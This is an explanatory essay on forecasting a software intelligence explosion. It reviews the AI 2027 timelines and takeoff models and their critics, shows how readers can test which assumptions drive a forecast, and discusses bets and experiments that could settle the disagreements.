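Greenblatt answers the frontier version with a thought experiment about a company that has OpenAI's chips, but whose employees think a tenth as fast and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. Greenblatt expects this company to progress much more slowly, perhaps by a factor of ten. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better researchers to run out at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. Davidson considers this the best argument against the frontier version, but a sceptic can answer that OpenAI's researchers already say they are short of compute, whereas the slower company's researchers would have more than they could use.

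In a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. That is close to the maximum speed-up from unlimited superintelligent labour if ρ is −0.4. None of the respondents had seen such a company, so their answers are informed opinions.

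Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10x is implausible and one below 30x is somewhat implausible. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and making every part of the software more efficient. He also thinks the formula is too pessimistic because, under it, the scarcest input limits all progress, whereas researchers need only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments.

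He puts particular weight on experiments needing less computing power as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This counts against a hard ceiling, provided that researchers can learn enough without enlarging their test models every time the best models improve. It counts less against Ho and Whitfill's low r, because the computing power needed for such experiments was already falling in the years their data cover, so the growth in efficiency they measured includes that benefit.

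Forethought published the argument as a rough research note, and Davidson says he could easily change his mind. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, slightly below the 0 that he and Eth had assumed. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute rises by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on existing hardware. A 100x gain is far smaller, so a ceiling on research speed of 32x or more would leave plenty of room for it. An r well below 1 is a greater threat to a 100x forecast, because it would slow research down long before it reached the ceiling.

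## Finding the assumption that decides a forecast

A takeoff forecast turns judgements about all these quantities, from r to experiment compute, into a date. Few readers can check every input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's current model. Usually a few inputs decide the result, and a reader doesn't need to be an expert to find them.

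A reader can start by listing every place where faster software progress enters the model, with the forecasters' reason for each value. Inputs that share a reason belong in one group, because if the reason is wrong, they are all wrong. The reader can then set the whole group to neutral values (for example, AI gives researchers no help), rerun the model, and record how far the median and both ends of the range move. The next step is to repeat this for any other group that moves the date in the same direction, and then for the groups combined. Changing one input at a time can make each look unimportant, because the others still make the forecast date earlier.

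*AI 2027* is a good forecast to practise on because its authors published their inputs, reasons and code.

### How the timelines models work

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a company will have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

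Their simpler model extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. In March 2025, the best model could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Lifland assumed that this length was doubling every 4.5 months and that a superhuman coder would need to complete tasks that take ten years of work. He gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, and a 10% chance that it would lengthen.

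The other model, which Lifland trusts more, starts when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds up the time needed to close seven gaps between that benchmark and real work, such as larger codebases and the lack of automatic feedback. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps total 42.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress.

Both models then shorten the wait, because AI helps with research along the way. The published code calculates the pace of progress as

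total rate = (algorithmic rate + compute rate) ÷ 2

The compute rate stays at 1, its 2024 pace, until 2029, then halves. The algorithmic rate grows exponentially from about 1.1 to 8.5 by the time the superhuman coder arrives. Overall progress is the average of the two rates, so it is then (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or 4.75 times as fast as in 2024. Progress that would take 42.5 months at the 2024 pace therefore takes about 22 months.

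### Listing the speedups and switching them off

| Where faster progress enters | Lifland's value | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time for task length | 4.5 months | A compromise between METR's long-run trend (7 months) and its trend since 2024 (3.5 months) |
| Chance that doublings keep getting quicker | 45% | The recent speed-up, and the idea that longer tasks need few new skills |
| Doubling time once AI masters RE-Bench | About 3 months | Partly, that doublings may have become quicker by then |
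| Algorithmic rate once AI masters RE-Bench | 1.05 to 1.6 | A guess about how much AI helps researchers |
| Algorithmic rate when the superhuman coder arrives | 8.5 | The takeoff forecast |

The rows in the table fall into two groups. The first three rest directly or indirectly on the recent speed-up in METR's trend, which Lifland and Jurkovic admit is based on few data points. The last two rest on beliefs about AI's help with research. A critic on LessWrong argued that these speedups rest on basically one intuition, that AI greatly helps AI research and so improves itself in a virtuous cycle. That is too simple, because Lifland and Jurkovic say the 45% chance doesn't include any help from AI.

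Another participant in that discussion doubted that the research speedups made a huge difference and guessed that removing them would move Lifland's median from about 2029 to about 2031. The participant then ran the code and got a median of March 2031. The critic replied that more speedups were hidden in other inputs, such as the three-month doubling time, and that the accelerating curve in the simpler model masks the effect of the research speedups.

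Adding two years makes the wait, counted from April 2025, about 1.6 times as long. That matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to prepare for 2027, but much less to someone asking whether superhuman coders will arrive within ten years.

The critic's point about masking is easy to check by hand. This table shows the time to a superhuman coder in the simpler model, using Lifland's median inputs. It leaves out a slowdown in hiring and compute growth that the code applies from 2028.

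| | With research speedups | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 20 months | 40 months |
| Every doubling takes the same time | 39 months | 76 months |

The dates in the left-hand column are within two months of those in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the group's later model and compares it with this one. Switching off either assumption adds about 20 months. Switching off both adds 56 months, compared with about 40 if the separate effects are summed. Someone who tested the assumptions one at a time would conclude that neither mattered very much.

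Reruns can also give different results. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, compared Lifland's preferred model with and without research speedups and found a difference of four years in the median, not two. The two comparisons may have switched off slightly different things, so anyone who reports a rerun should give its exact settings.

The code also had a mistake that made AI speed up algorithmic progress more than Lifland and Jurkovic intended. When AI was halfway to a superhuman coder, progress was 3.06 times as fast as without AI, instead of 1.87 times. They found that this had made the median date about nine months earlier.

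### What the takeoff model depends on

*AI 2027*'s takeoff model begins with a superhuman coder in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to reach each later milestone on a fixed stock of chips. Their medians are 4 years to match the best human AI researcher, another 19 to far surpass that researcher, and another 95 to reach general superintelligence. They divide these 118 years by their progress multipliers, which rise from 5 to 2,000. With median inputs, the takeoff lasts about ten months. The first stage takes nearly half of that time, when the multiplier is only 5 to 25.

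The 19-year and 95-year estimates both depend on a guess that people would need 5 years to get from an AI as good as a company's median researcher to one as good as its best. A formula for diminishing returns extends that guess to the later gaps. If the guess were 10 years, the 19 years would become 60 and the 95 more than 500. Doubling the first gap as well, from 4 years to 8, would make the takeoff last about two years and eight months.

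Three of the four multipliers also rely on the same survey, in which eight AI researchers, friends of the forecasters, estimated the value of having only top researchers. The multiplier of 25 uses half of the median answer. The respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to better choice of experiments, and squaring that factor gives the roughly tenfold step from 25 to 250. The step from 250 to 2,000 extends the same reasoning.

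### Does the structure decide the answer?

titotal, a computational physicist, objects less to particular values than to the equations. If each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, wherever the curve starts. A Reddit user lowered the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave 2026 as the likeliest time for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035. A forecast that barely responds to what AI can do now isn't learning much from the data.

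The data can't show which curve is right either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted very closely. By 2030, one curve reaches infinite task length, while the other reaches tasks only a few months long. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead uses dates that the forecasters entered themselves. Lifland says the curve informed those dates.

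Another of titotal's objections turned out to be about the coding mistake. The speedup equation, when run backwards, implies that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The equation the forecasters intended doesn't have this problem, because the pace it gives never falls below that of unaided researchers. Testing a model against the past can therefore reveal errors that someone reading its description would miss.

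Lifland defends the accelerating curve in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. He argues that an AI that can do 100-year tasks can already plan and correct its mistakes, so it needs few new skills for 500-year tasks. He also argues that if AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its task length has no limit, so the curve must bend upwards at some point. This is a reasonable case that growth will accelerate eventually. It doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025, or that 10% is the right number, and Lifland says setting the shape of the curve is very hard.

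The blogger nostalgebraist has raised the same problem more generally. Writing about both *AI 2027* and an earlier forecast, he argued that forecasters should state up front the assumptions that tightly constrain a model. A commenter who agreed thought that the basic assumptions already fix the conclusion, so it is more useful to test whether a software intelligence explosion is possible at all than to refine parameter ranges.

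Lifland replied that the takeoff model doesn't assume an explosion. Many of its simulations don't produce one, and the 90th percentile for superintelligence is after 2100. Readers can also enter their own numbers and get less than a 50% chance of an explosion. He is right that the model allows a wide range of outcomes. If the 5-year guess is raised to 25 years, the top of the forecasters' own range, the same formulas give a takeoff of nearly four decades.

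Kokotajlo and Lifland list uncertainty about the multipliers among the things they didn't have time to model, so every simulation uses the same four values. If limited experiment compute capped research at 6 times its human pace, as it would if ρ were −0.4, the 118 years of human research would take about 20 years. The simulations' wide range doesn't cover this possibility, although it is one of the main objections to a fast takeoff. Readers can enter lower multipliers themselves, but only if they know that the multipliers are what they disagree with.

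### What changed the forecasters' minds

The forecasters' revisions support the critics' view that a model's structure matters more than its data. In May 2025, Lifland updated both timelines models with changes that he says Peter Johnson, an early critic, suggested or inspired. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research, moved the simpler model's median by 13 months and the preferred model's by 8.

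| Lifland's forecast for a superhuman coder | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler model, April 2025 | October 2025 | August 2027 | 2039 |
| Simpler model, May 2025 | April 2026 | February 2029 | 2052 |
| Preferred model, April 2025 | December 2025 | December 2028 | After 2050 |
| Preferred model, May 2025 | February 2026 | March 2030 | 2095 |

The early end of each range hardly moved, while the simpler model's late end moved by 13 years. The medians alone don't show that the updates did little to rule out a very early arrival.

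The December 2025 model, with median inputs, predicts a superhuman coder at the end of 2031, five years later than the simpler model does with an accelerating curve. About two of those years come from assuming that AI has less effect on research before it can fully automate coding, which partly corrects the coding mistake. Including experiment compute adds a year, slower growth in chips and staff adds another, and new parameter values account for the rest. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that better modelling changed its forecasters' views more than new evidence about AI did. Kokotajlo makes a stronger claim about takeoff, writing that for now "disputes about the proper way to model takeoff matter more than evidence" about particular parameters.

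### Research taste

The newer model separates two things that the older one combined in its multipliers:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

*Experiment throughput* is how much experimental work a company gets done with its coders and chips. Extra coding helps less and less because the company has a limited number of chips to run experiments on. *Research taste* is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, so better taste lets a company discover more with the same chips. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, better taste alone is usually enough to make progress accelerate.

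This happens only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Let m be the number of times AI's taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and let β measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of research speed then takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. The median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, which is equivalent to an r of about 0.8.

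The value of m depends partly on a survey in which AI researchers estimated how much faster algorithmic progress would be with a top researcher's taste instead of a median researcher's. The central estimate was 3.7x. In the model, a top researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation makes taste about 1.5 times as good. The model applies the same rule to AI that is better than any person, so an error in the survey compounds as AI improves.

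The table shows what happens if only the survey answer changes, with the first doubling fixed at one month. It leaves out better coding, extra chips and the limits of intelligence.

| Top researcher's taste compared with the median | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for seven doublings of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.6 | 44 years |
| 3.7x | 1.2 | 13 months |
| 5.3x | 1 | 7 months |
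| 8x | 0.87 | 5 months |

People could easily disagree about whether their best colleagues have 2 or 5 times the taste of an average colleague, and nobody has measured the difference.

The other part of m, the rate at which AI's taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general, is even less certain. The forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI has passed through the human range at other skills. Lifland told AXRP that this is the most important parameter for a fast intelligence explosion and that essentially nobody has studied it publicly. The median values imply a gain in taste of about 1.35 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute. That is close to Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2 for ability in general, but Greenblatt relied mainly on exams and contests, which don't test how well someone chooses experiments.

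With this much uncertainty, doublings speed up through taste alone in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* takeoff model. The median simulation no longer has this speedup. Whether a simulation has it depends mostly on numbers that the forecasters had to guess.

### When a model is useful to someone who disagrees with it

A model built from its authors' beliefs can still show other people where they disagree. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, entered its own estimates into the preferred timelines model. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reports that its median for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. FutureSearch was more optimistic than Lifland about task length, allowing 12.7 months for the task-length gap where he allowed 18. They differed most over AI learning to work without outside feedback,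 for which FutureSearch allowed 18.3 months and Lifland 6. Even someone who accepts neither forecast can learn from this that evidence about AI's performance on vaguely specified projects could bring the two closer together.

A model is also informative when its results surprise the people who built it, because they then add something to what those people already believed. Kokotajlo felt that full automation of coding was less than five years away, but the newer model gave later dates. He moved his forecast later because he thought his intuition was probably wrong.

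Someone who rejects the equations gets neither benefit. If a reader doubts that success on longer coding tasks leads to automated research, changing the task-length inputs won't help. titotal doesn't object to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but warns against basing life decisions on them. That is good advice about the exact dates. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the possibility that superhuman coding arrives early, because some of the six curves titotal drew to show how many stories fit the data also reach it within two or three years.

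A reader who doubts a model's structure can compare its forecasts with those of a model built differently. METR's simpler model has 8 parameters and leaves out full coding automation and superhuman research taste, the two assumptions behind the AI Futures Project's fast forecasts. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the METR model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035. Very large gains within a decade therefore don't depend on research taste, although the AI Futures Project's fastest takeoffs still require it.

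## Why the debate stalls, and the bets and experiments that could move it

A bet can help people who disagree about how to model takeoff, because each side has to name something it expects and the other doesn't. Peter Johnson, one of the first critics of the numbers behind *AI 2027*, proposed one in spring 2025. He offered to bet that no future model would match the general performance of Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model from March 2022, while cutting training compute by the equivalent of 3.5x per year since Chinchilla came out.

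### Johnson's bet

Johnson thought these terms were generous because he would lose his whole stake if a model showed a gain of just 60x, while the timelines models behind *AI 2027* implied about 114x. Those models assume that algorithms improve about as fast as computing power has been growing. Johnson took that to mean 4.6x a year, which gives 4.6^3.1, or about 114x, over the 3.1 years since Chinchilla's release. (He first wrote 143x because he miscounted the months.) No simulation assumed less than this, because the forecasters left out uncertainty about the rate.

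The gain needed to beat Johnson would rise over time. By April 2026, when he would start to make a profit, a gain of 150x would still have been enough to beat him. The forecasters' model assumed about 450x, so anyone who believed it should have been glad to bet against him.

One of the forecasters answered that the lowest rate in the model wasn't the lowest he thought possible. He said that every model simplifies, the team had limited time, and including uncertainty about this rate wouldn't have changed the overall conclusions. Johnson replied that either the bet was fair or the model's range didn't represent the forecasters' beliefs, in which case readers shouldn't treat it as a range of reasonable outcomes. The forecaster said he would probably add the uncertainty to the model. Johnson's argument is strong as a point about how to present a forecast but weaker as evidence about takeoff,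 since a forecast can leave out one source of uncertainty and still be roughly right.

### Six times less compute, or nine?

Another commenter objected that the benchmarks Johnson had chosen don't measure how useful a model is for software engineering or AI research, and might miss gains from reinforcement learning. The commenter suggested using SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, or METR's tasks, with GPT-4 as the baseline. Two years after GPT-4, some model should be able to do as well with a tenth of the compute.

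Then the commenter noticed that this had perhaps already happened. DeepSeek-V3 did better than GPT-4 on such tasks, and Epoch AI estimated that training it took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

That is a reduction of about 6x. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and over that period Johnson's 3.5x a year would come to 9x and the forecasters' 4.6x to 14x. The commenter thought V3's better scores made up for the shortfall. Johnson disagreed, and added that GPT-4 was a poor baseline because it hadn't used its compute efficiently. If so, a later model could beat it without any advance in the best methods. He also noted that many people suspected DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of other companies' models. The commenter answered that most people considered GPT-4 efficient for its time, and that competitors took a while to match it.

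A 6x reduction in 21 months is 2.8x a year, and that is a minimum because V3 is also the better model. If DeepSeek could have matched GPT-4 with two-thirds of the compute it used for V3, the rate would have been 3.5x and the example would have supported the forecasters. To find out, someone would have had to train smaller and smaller versions of V3 until one was only as good as GPT-4, and nobody had a commercial reason to do that. Without an agreed measure of "the same performance", both sides could conclude from the same two models that they were right.

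### Where the bet stands now

In early December 2026, 4.7 years after Chinchilla's release, Johnson's threshold is 3.5^4.7, or about 360x. LLM Reference's *Chinchilla 70B* lists 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the product of the two, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. To beat Johnson, a developer would have to match Chinchilla with about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 4.6x a year, the forecasters' model implies about 1,300x by the same date, or 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

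No released model appears to have met Johnson's threshold, but hardly anyone has tried. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, or roughly half as much as Chinchilla. It is also much stronger than Chinchilla, so the comparison shows a saving of at least 2x, but not how large the saving could have been. The lack of a qualifying model is therefore only weak evidence for Johnson. It does suggest against applying the fastest estimates of progress to old models. If efficiency had improved 10x a year since 2022, matching Chinchilla would now take about half a day on one top-end chip.

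The choice of tests could decide the result. Google DeepMind (2022) compared Chinchilla with earlier models on MMLU, the trivia test TriviaQA, and five tests of reading and common sense. With 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a developer could train a model with one billion parameters on about 270 billion tokens. A model that small might do well on common sense tests, but it has much less room than Chinchilla to store facts, so including the trivia test favors Johnson's position.

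Someone could settle much of this by trying it, because the computing power for one attempt would cost less than $4,000. A contest could offer a prize to the first team to match Chinchilla within the limit, much as nanochat gave people a reason to reproduce GPT-2 cheaply. The organizers would have to decide whether teams may use training text written by a stronger model. If they allow it, a win would show that catch-up progress is fast but would show very little about progress at the frontier.

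### Who has to do the work

Johnson and the commenter also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Johnson said that one pair of models that might break his threshold was no reason to think the bet was wrong. He also said that he shouldn't have to prove GPT-4 inefficient when he had already offered to bet money on a baseline he trusted.

A forecaster could also ask a critic to say which input is wrong. Johnson answered that he couldn't argue against the speedups one at a time when they all had the same justification, and the reruns of *AI 2027*'s simpler model support his answer.

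Johnson later found a speedup that the medians don't show. Once AI has mastered RE-Bench, the forecasters' preferred model gives a 10% chance that task length doubles in half a month or less, and a 10% chance that it takes 18 months or more. Johnson argued that their log-normal distribution makes extremely short doubling times far too likely. If he is right, the model can produce early dates even with a sensible median.

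The forecasters had said they lacked time to include every uncertainty. Johnson found it unreasonable to expect critics, who had less time and support, to do that modelling for them. But a forecaster can't rebuild a model for every critic either. It is fairer for the forecaster to say what evidence would change a number and for the critic to offer a different one. Rohin Shah did this in the argument about catch-up progress, and it worked much better.

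### A forecast in place of a bet

After Shah criticised the lines that Aaron Scher drew through models with similar scores, Scher offered to bet. Shah declined, because agreeing on terms and settling a bet takes so much time that the stake would have to be six or seven figures to be worth it. Shah thought it more reasonable for people to just say what they expect, and then made a forecast.

Shah's prediction started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Shah predicted that by 29 September 2026, the least compute used to train any model that had reached a score of 65 would be about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. That would be a 13-fold reduction in a year, with a range of about 4-fold to 63-fold.

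Scher also considered this quite likely, and had expected Shah to name a much slower rate. They had been arguing about whether the method was reliable, though they expected much the same future. Shah added that a falling cost of reaching a benchmark score overstates algorithmic progress, so the two could agree on a forecast and still disagree about what it would show.

Nobody can check the result directly, because the scale is no longer in use. In December 2025, Artificial Analysis replaced the version of the index that Shah used, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. VentureBeat reported that the best models scored 50 or below on the replacement, compared with 73 before. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index again, dropping one test because the best models had become too good at it. The highest score was then 60. Someone who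 checked Shah's forecast against that list without noticing the change would have concluded that no model had reached 65.

By late September only three of the ten original tests remained. Version 5.0 removed those in October, replacing one with a related test. Artificial Analysis no longer reports scores for some of the old tests.

Someone could still run the old tests on a promising model, but they would also need to know its training compute. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 52 on the version of the index then in use, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. The Qwen model would very probably pass 65 on the old scale, but even a small model can take a lot of compute to train. If Alibaba used as much text as it did for its 2025 models, about 36 trillion tokens, training Qwen 3.8 27B took nearly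 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. To match Shah's central estimate, Alibaba would have had to train it on fewer than two trillion tokens.

Missing figures of this kind had already affected Scher's estimates. Scher left out OpenAI's o1 because there was no good public estimate of its training compute. The model would have been the first at Grok 3's level, and OpenAI plausibly used less compute for it than xAI used for Grok 3. If so, including o1 would have removed Grok 3 from the line for that score, which is the most disputed line in the study, and made the line less steep.

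### The mathematics olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had more success in settling a bet, but they learned less about takeoff from the result than they wanted. During their 2021 debate, they looked for a question on which they disagreed. They chose whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's contest. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.

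Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The stake was a forecaster's credibility, which he measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the result twice the probability that Christiano did, and would earn

log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit

If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit. A small gain is appropriate because both expected AI to fail.

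He also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The opposite result should have changed his view much less. He gave gold an 8% chance, so the chance of both gold and a hard takeoff was 4% (8% × 50%). The other 26 percentage points of his original 30% fell in the 92% of cases without gold. If no AI had won gold, his probability of a hard takeoff should therefore have fallen only to about 28% (26/92).

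In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's Math Olympiad problems. According to an OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked under the same rules as the students, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet.

The terms still caused some confusion. Yudkowsky had talked about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano explained on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had meant an AI built before the contest. They had borrowed the idea from a public challenge that also required developers to release the AI's code before the first day. Yudkowsky had dismissed that rule as irrelevant to whether the capability existed. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano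 confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky had earned his bit. Christiano had originally suggested that a win should give Yudkowsky's views twice as much weight as Christiano's. A reader objected that neither had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed, moved the suggestion to a footnote, and said it would be reasonable not to change one's views much because of the result.

He had also warned that the bet had little to do with their main disagreement, which was about fields where many people compete for something valuable. Few people had been working on automatic theorem proving, it had little economic value, and there was almost no earlier trend to extend. He and Yudkowsky also expected similar methods to succeed. After the market resolved, one reader said they had lost track of which views had led to the disagreement.

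### Evidence that arrives too late

Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried to find a better question to bet on. Yudkowsky listed events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly collect any winnings until just before the world ended. They also looked for predictions that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days".

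A sudden takeoff and a gradual one can look much the same until takeoff begins. In 2022, DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could do many kinds of task. Some readers on LessWrong described it as a general intelligence below human level, while others found it underwhelming and years overdue. A gradualist could see Gato as the early, weak version of general AI that gradualism predicts. Someone who expected a sudden change could say that Gato lacked the important kind of generality, and so was no evidence either way.

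Nate Soares of MIRI, who took part in the 2021 discussions, noticed that the two sides also had trouble using each other's models. Each took the other's view to predict things its supporters wouldn't have predicted, and counted it against the view when those predictions failed. A critic should therefore ask the other side for its predictions before testing them.

The statistical models have a similar weakness. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill point out that the usual formula for returns to research was written for whole economies, where research staff and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The formula might still work, but no past data cover growth anywhere near that fast, and by the time such data exist it may be too late to prepare.

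### Experiments that could come sooner

Ho and Whitfill concluded in 2025 that more theory and more statistical analysis of existing data would add little, and that experiments would now be more useful. For example, they propose randomly assigning researchers computing budgets of different sizes and comparing how much each group innovates. Randomization removes a problem with ordinary spending records, which are hard to interpret because a company with excellent researchers may also attract the money to buy more chips.

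Such a trial could even provide evidence about conditions that don't exist yet. In the standard formula for combining labour and compute, a team with a thousandth of the usual compute has the same ratio of labour to compute as a company with a thousand times the usual labour. If the two inputs have equal weight, the team would work at about 3% of its normal pace if ρ is 0, which implies no ceiling on research speed, and at about 0.5% if ρ is −0.4, which implies a ceiling of about 6x. Those two paces differ more than sixfold. A tenfold cut in compute would be much less informative, because the paces would be 32% and 24%.

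The trial would need many teams, since one lucky idea can be worth more than a year of ordinary work. Teams with very little compute could study only tiny models, so if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, we would learn little about what a leading company could do. People may also use a small budget differently than automated researchers would.

Another experiment would separate the effects of data and algorithms. Researchers could train models with an old and a new algorithm on old and new data, in all four combinations. Suppose the new algorithm alone gives a 3x gain and the new data alone gives 4x. If both together give 12x, the two gains are independent, and if they give 30x, each makes the other more valuable. Studies of existing models can't separate the two this way because developers usually changed both at once.

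Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would look less likely if most software progress turned out to come from better data. That holds if human experts have to write the data, but less so if AI can generate it. The experiment should therefore record how developers made the new data and how much compute that took. Otherwise, a large effect from data could support either side.

They also want more studies of whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. If they usually do, a fixed stock of chips would hold research back less. The final step of such a study is a full-size training run, which only a few companies can afford.

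One reader of the proposal thought it should instead study the work that AI would have to take over and the obstacles to automating it, such as AI's need for huge numbers of examples and its difficulty in learning on the job. That would be good evidence about when AI can do all of AI research, but not about whether progress would then accelerate, which is what Ho and Whitfill want to know. They don't expect experiments to settle the matter either, since someone can still put good data into a bad model. As a cheaper check, they also suggest looking at whether important advances come mainly from the companies with the most compute or from the same few researchers.

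### What companies could publish

AI companies have probably already run some of the best experiments. Tom Davidson asks them to publish how well their newest methods perform with the previous year's training compute, so that outsiders can see how much of the rumoured 10x yearly gain remains when compute stays fixed. A company could publish its gains with and without the larger training run and reveal almost nothing about its methods.

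If the gain fell from 10x to 8x, scale dependence would be a minor correction. A fall from 10x to 2x would make most published estimates of r look far too high. Calculating r from either result would also require knowing how fast research effort grew. Discovering the methods might also have depended on growing experiment compute, even if the finished methods work well without it.

Tadepalli's simulations suggest that data on the efficiency rate would be the most useful. In them, learning that rate alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how the efficiency rate combines with the others. Learning the efficiency rate would be roughly as informative as a result that moves a forecaster from about 50% to either 16% or 84%. By comparison, the olympiad result moved Christiano's estimate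 of a hard takeoff by 20 percentage points, and the opposite result would have moved it by two.

The 45% applies only within Tadepalli's model, which leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Someone who thinks those shortages matter most would learn less from the efficiency rate. Even a perfect measurement of that rate would describe only past progress, and the rate could change once AI does the research.

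The most useful figure would be how much computing power a company's models need to complete a fixed set of research tasks at a fixed quality, reported every few months. Outsiders have to infer it from prices or training efficiency. Developers also publish different statistics, so nobody can compare them. Anthropic has gone further than most. It sorted its model research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each. But it published only the overall shares, so Tadepalli couldn't use the categories and had to use METR's test tasks instead.

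### Writing a claim that someone can check

A claim about a sudden gain should contain enough detail for a stranger to decide later whether it came true. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Part of the claim | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What the multiplier multiplies, and on which version of which test | Compute-equivalent gain in pre-training, measured by how well models predict a sealed set of new code and research papers |
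| Baseline | The old method and its date | The same company's best method on 1 January 2027 |
| Compute condition | What stays fixed and what counts | Both methods use 10²⁴ FLOP, including any compute used to write training data |
| Date | When the gain must exist | 31 March 2027 |
| Threshold | The smallest gain that counts | 10x |
| Probability | A number | 8% |
| What each result would change | A wider belief, before and after | Chance of a software intelligence explosion by 2030: now 20%, rising to 79% if the gain happens and falling to 15% if it doesn't |

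The sealed test has to stay the same until the deadline, even if everyone has moved on to harder tests. Someone, perhaps an outside evaluator such as METR, also has to be able to see the company's results. If the company doesn't show them to anyone, the outcome is unknown, and neither side should count it as a win.

The last two rows have to agree with each other. Suppose the forecaster thinks the 10x gain has a 30% chance of happening if an explosion is coming by 2030, and a 2% chance otherwise. The overall chance is then

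0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.076

or about 8%. If the gain happens, the chance of an explosion becomes 0.06 ÷ 0.076, or 79%. If it doesn't, the chance becomes 0.14 ÷ 0.924, or 15%.

A sceptic can use the same table with different numbers. Suppose they start with a 2% chance of an explosion but accept the table's chances of a 10x gain, which are 30% if an explosion is on the way and 2% if it isn't. They should then give the gain a probability of 2.6% and, if it happened, raise their chance of an explosion to 23%. A sceptic who would still say 2% after the gain must think it was about equally likely either way, and can then explain why.
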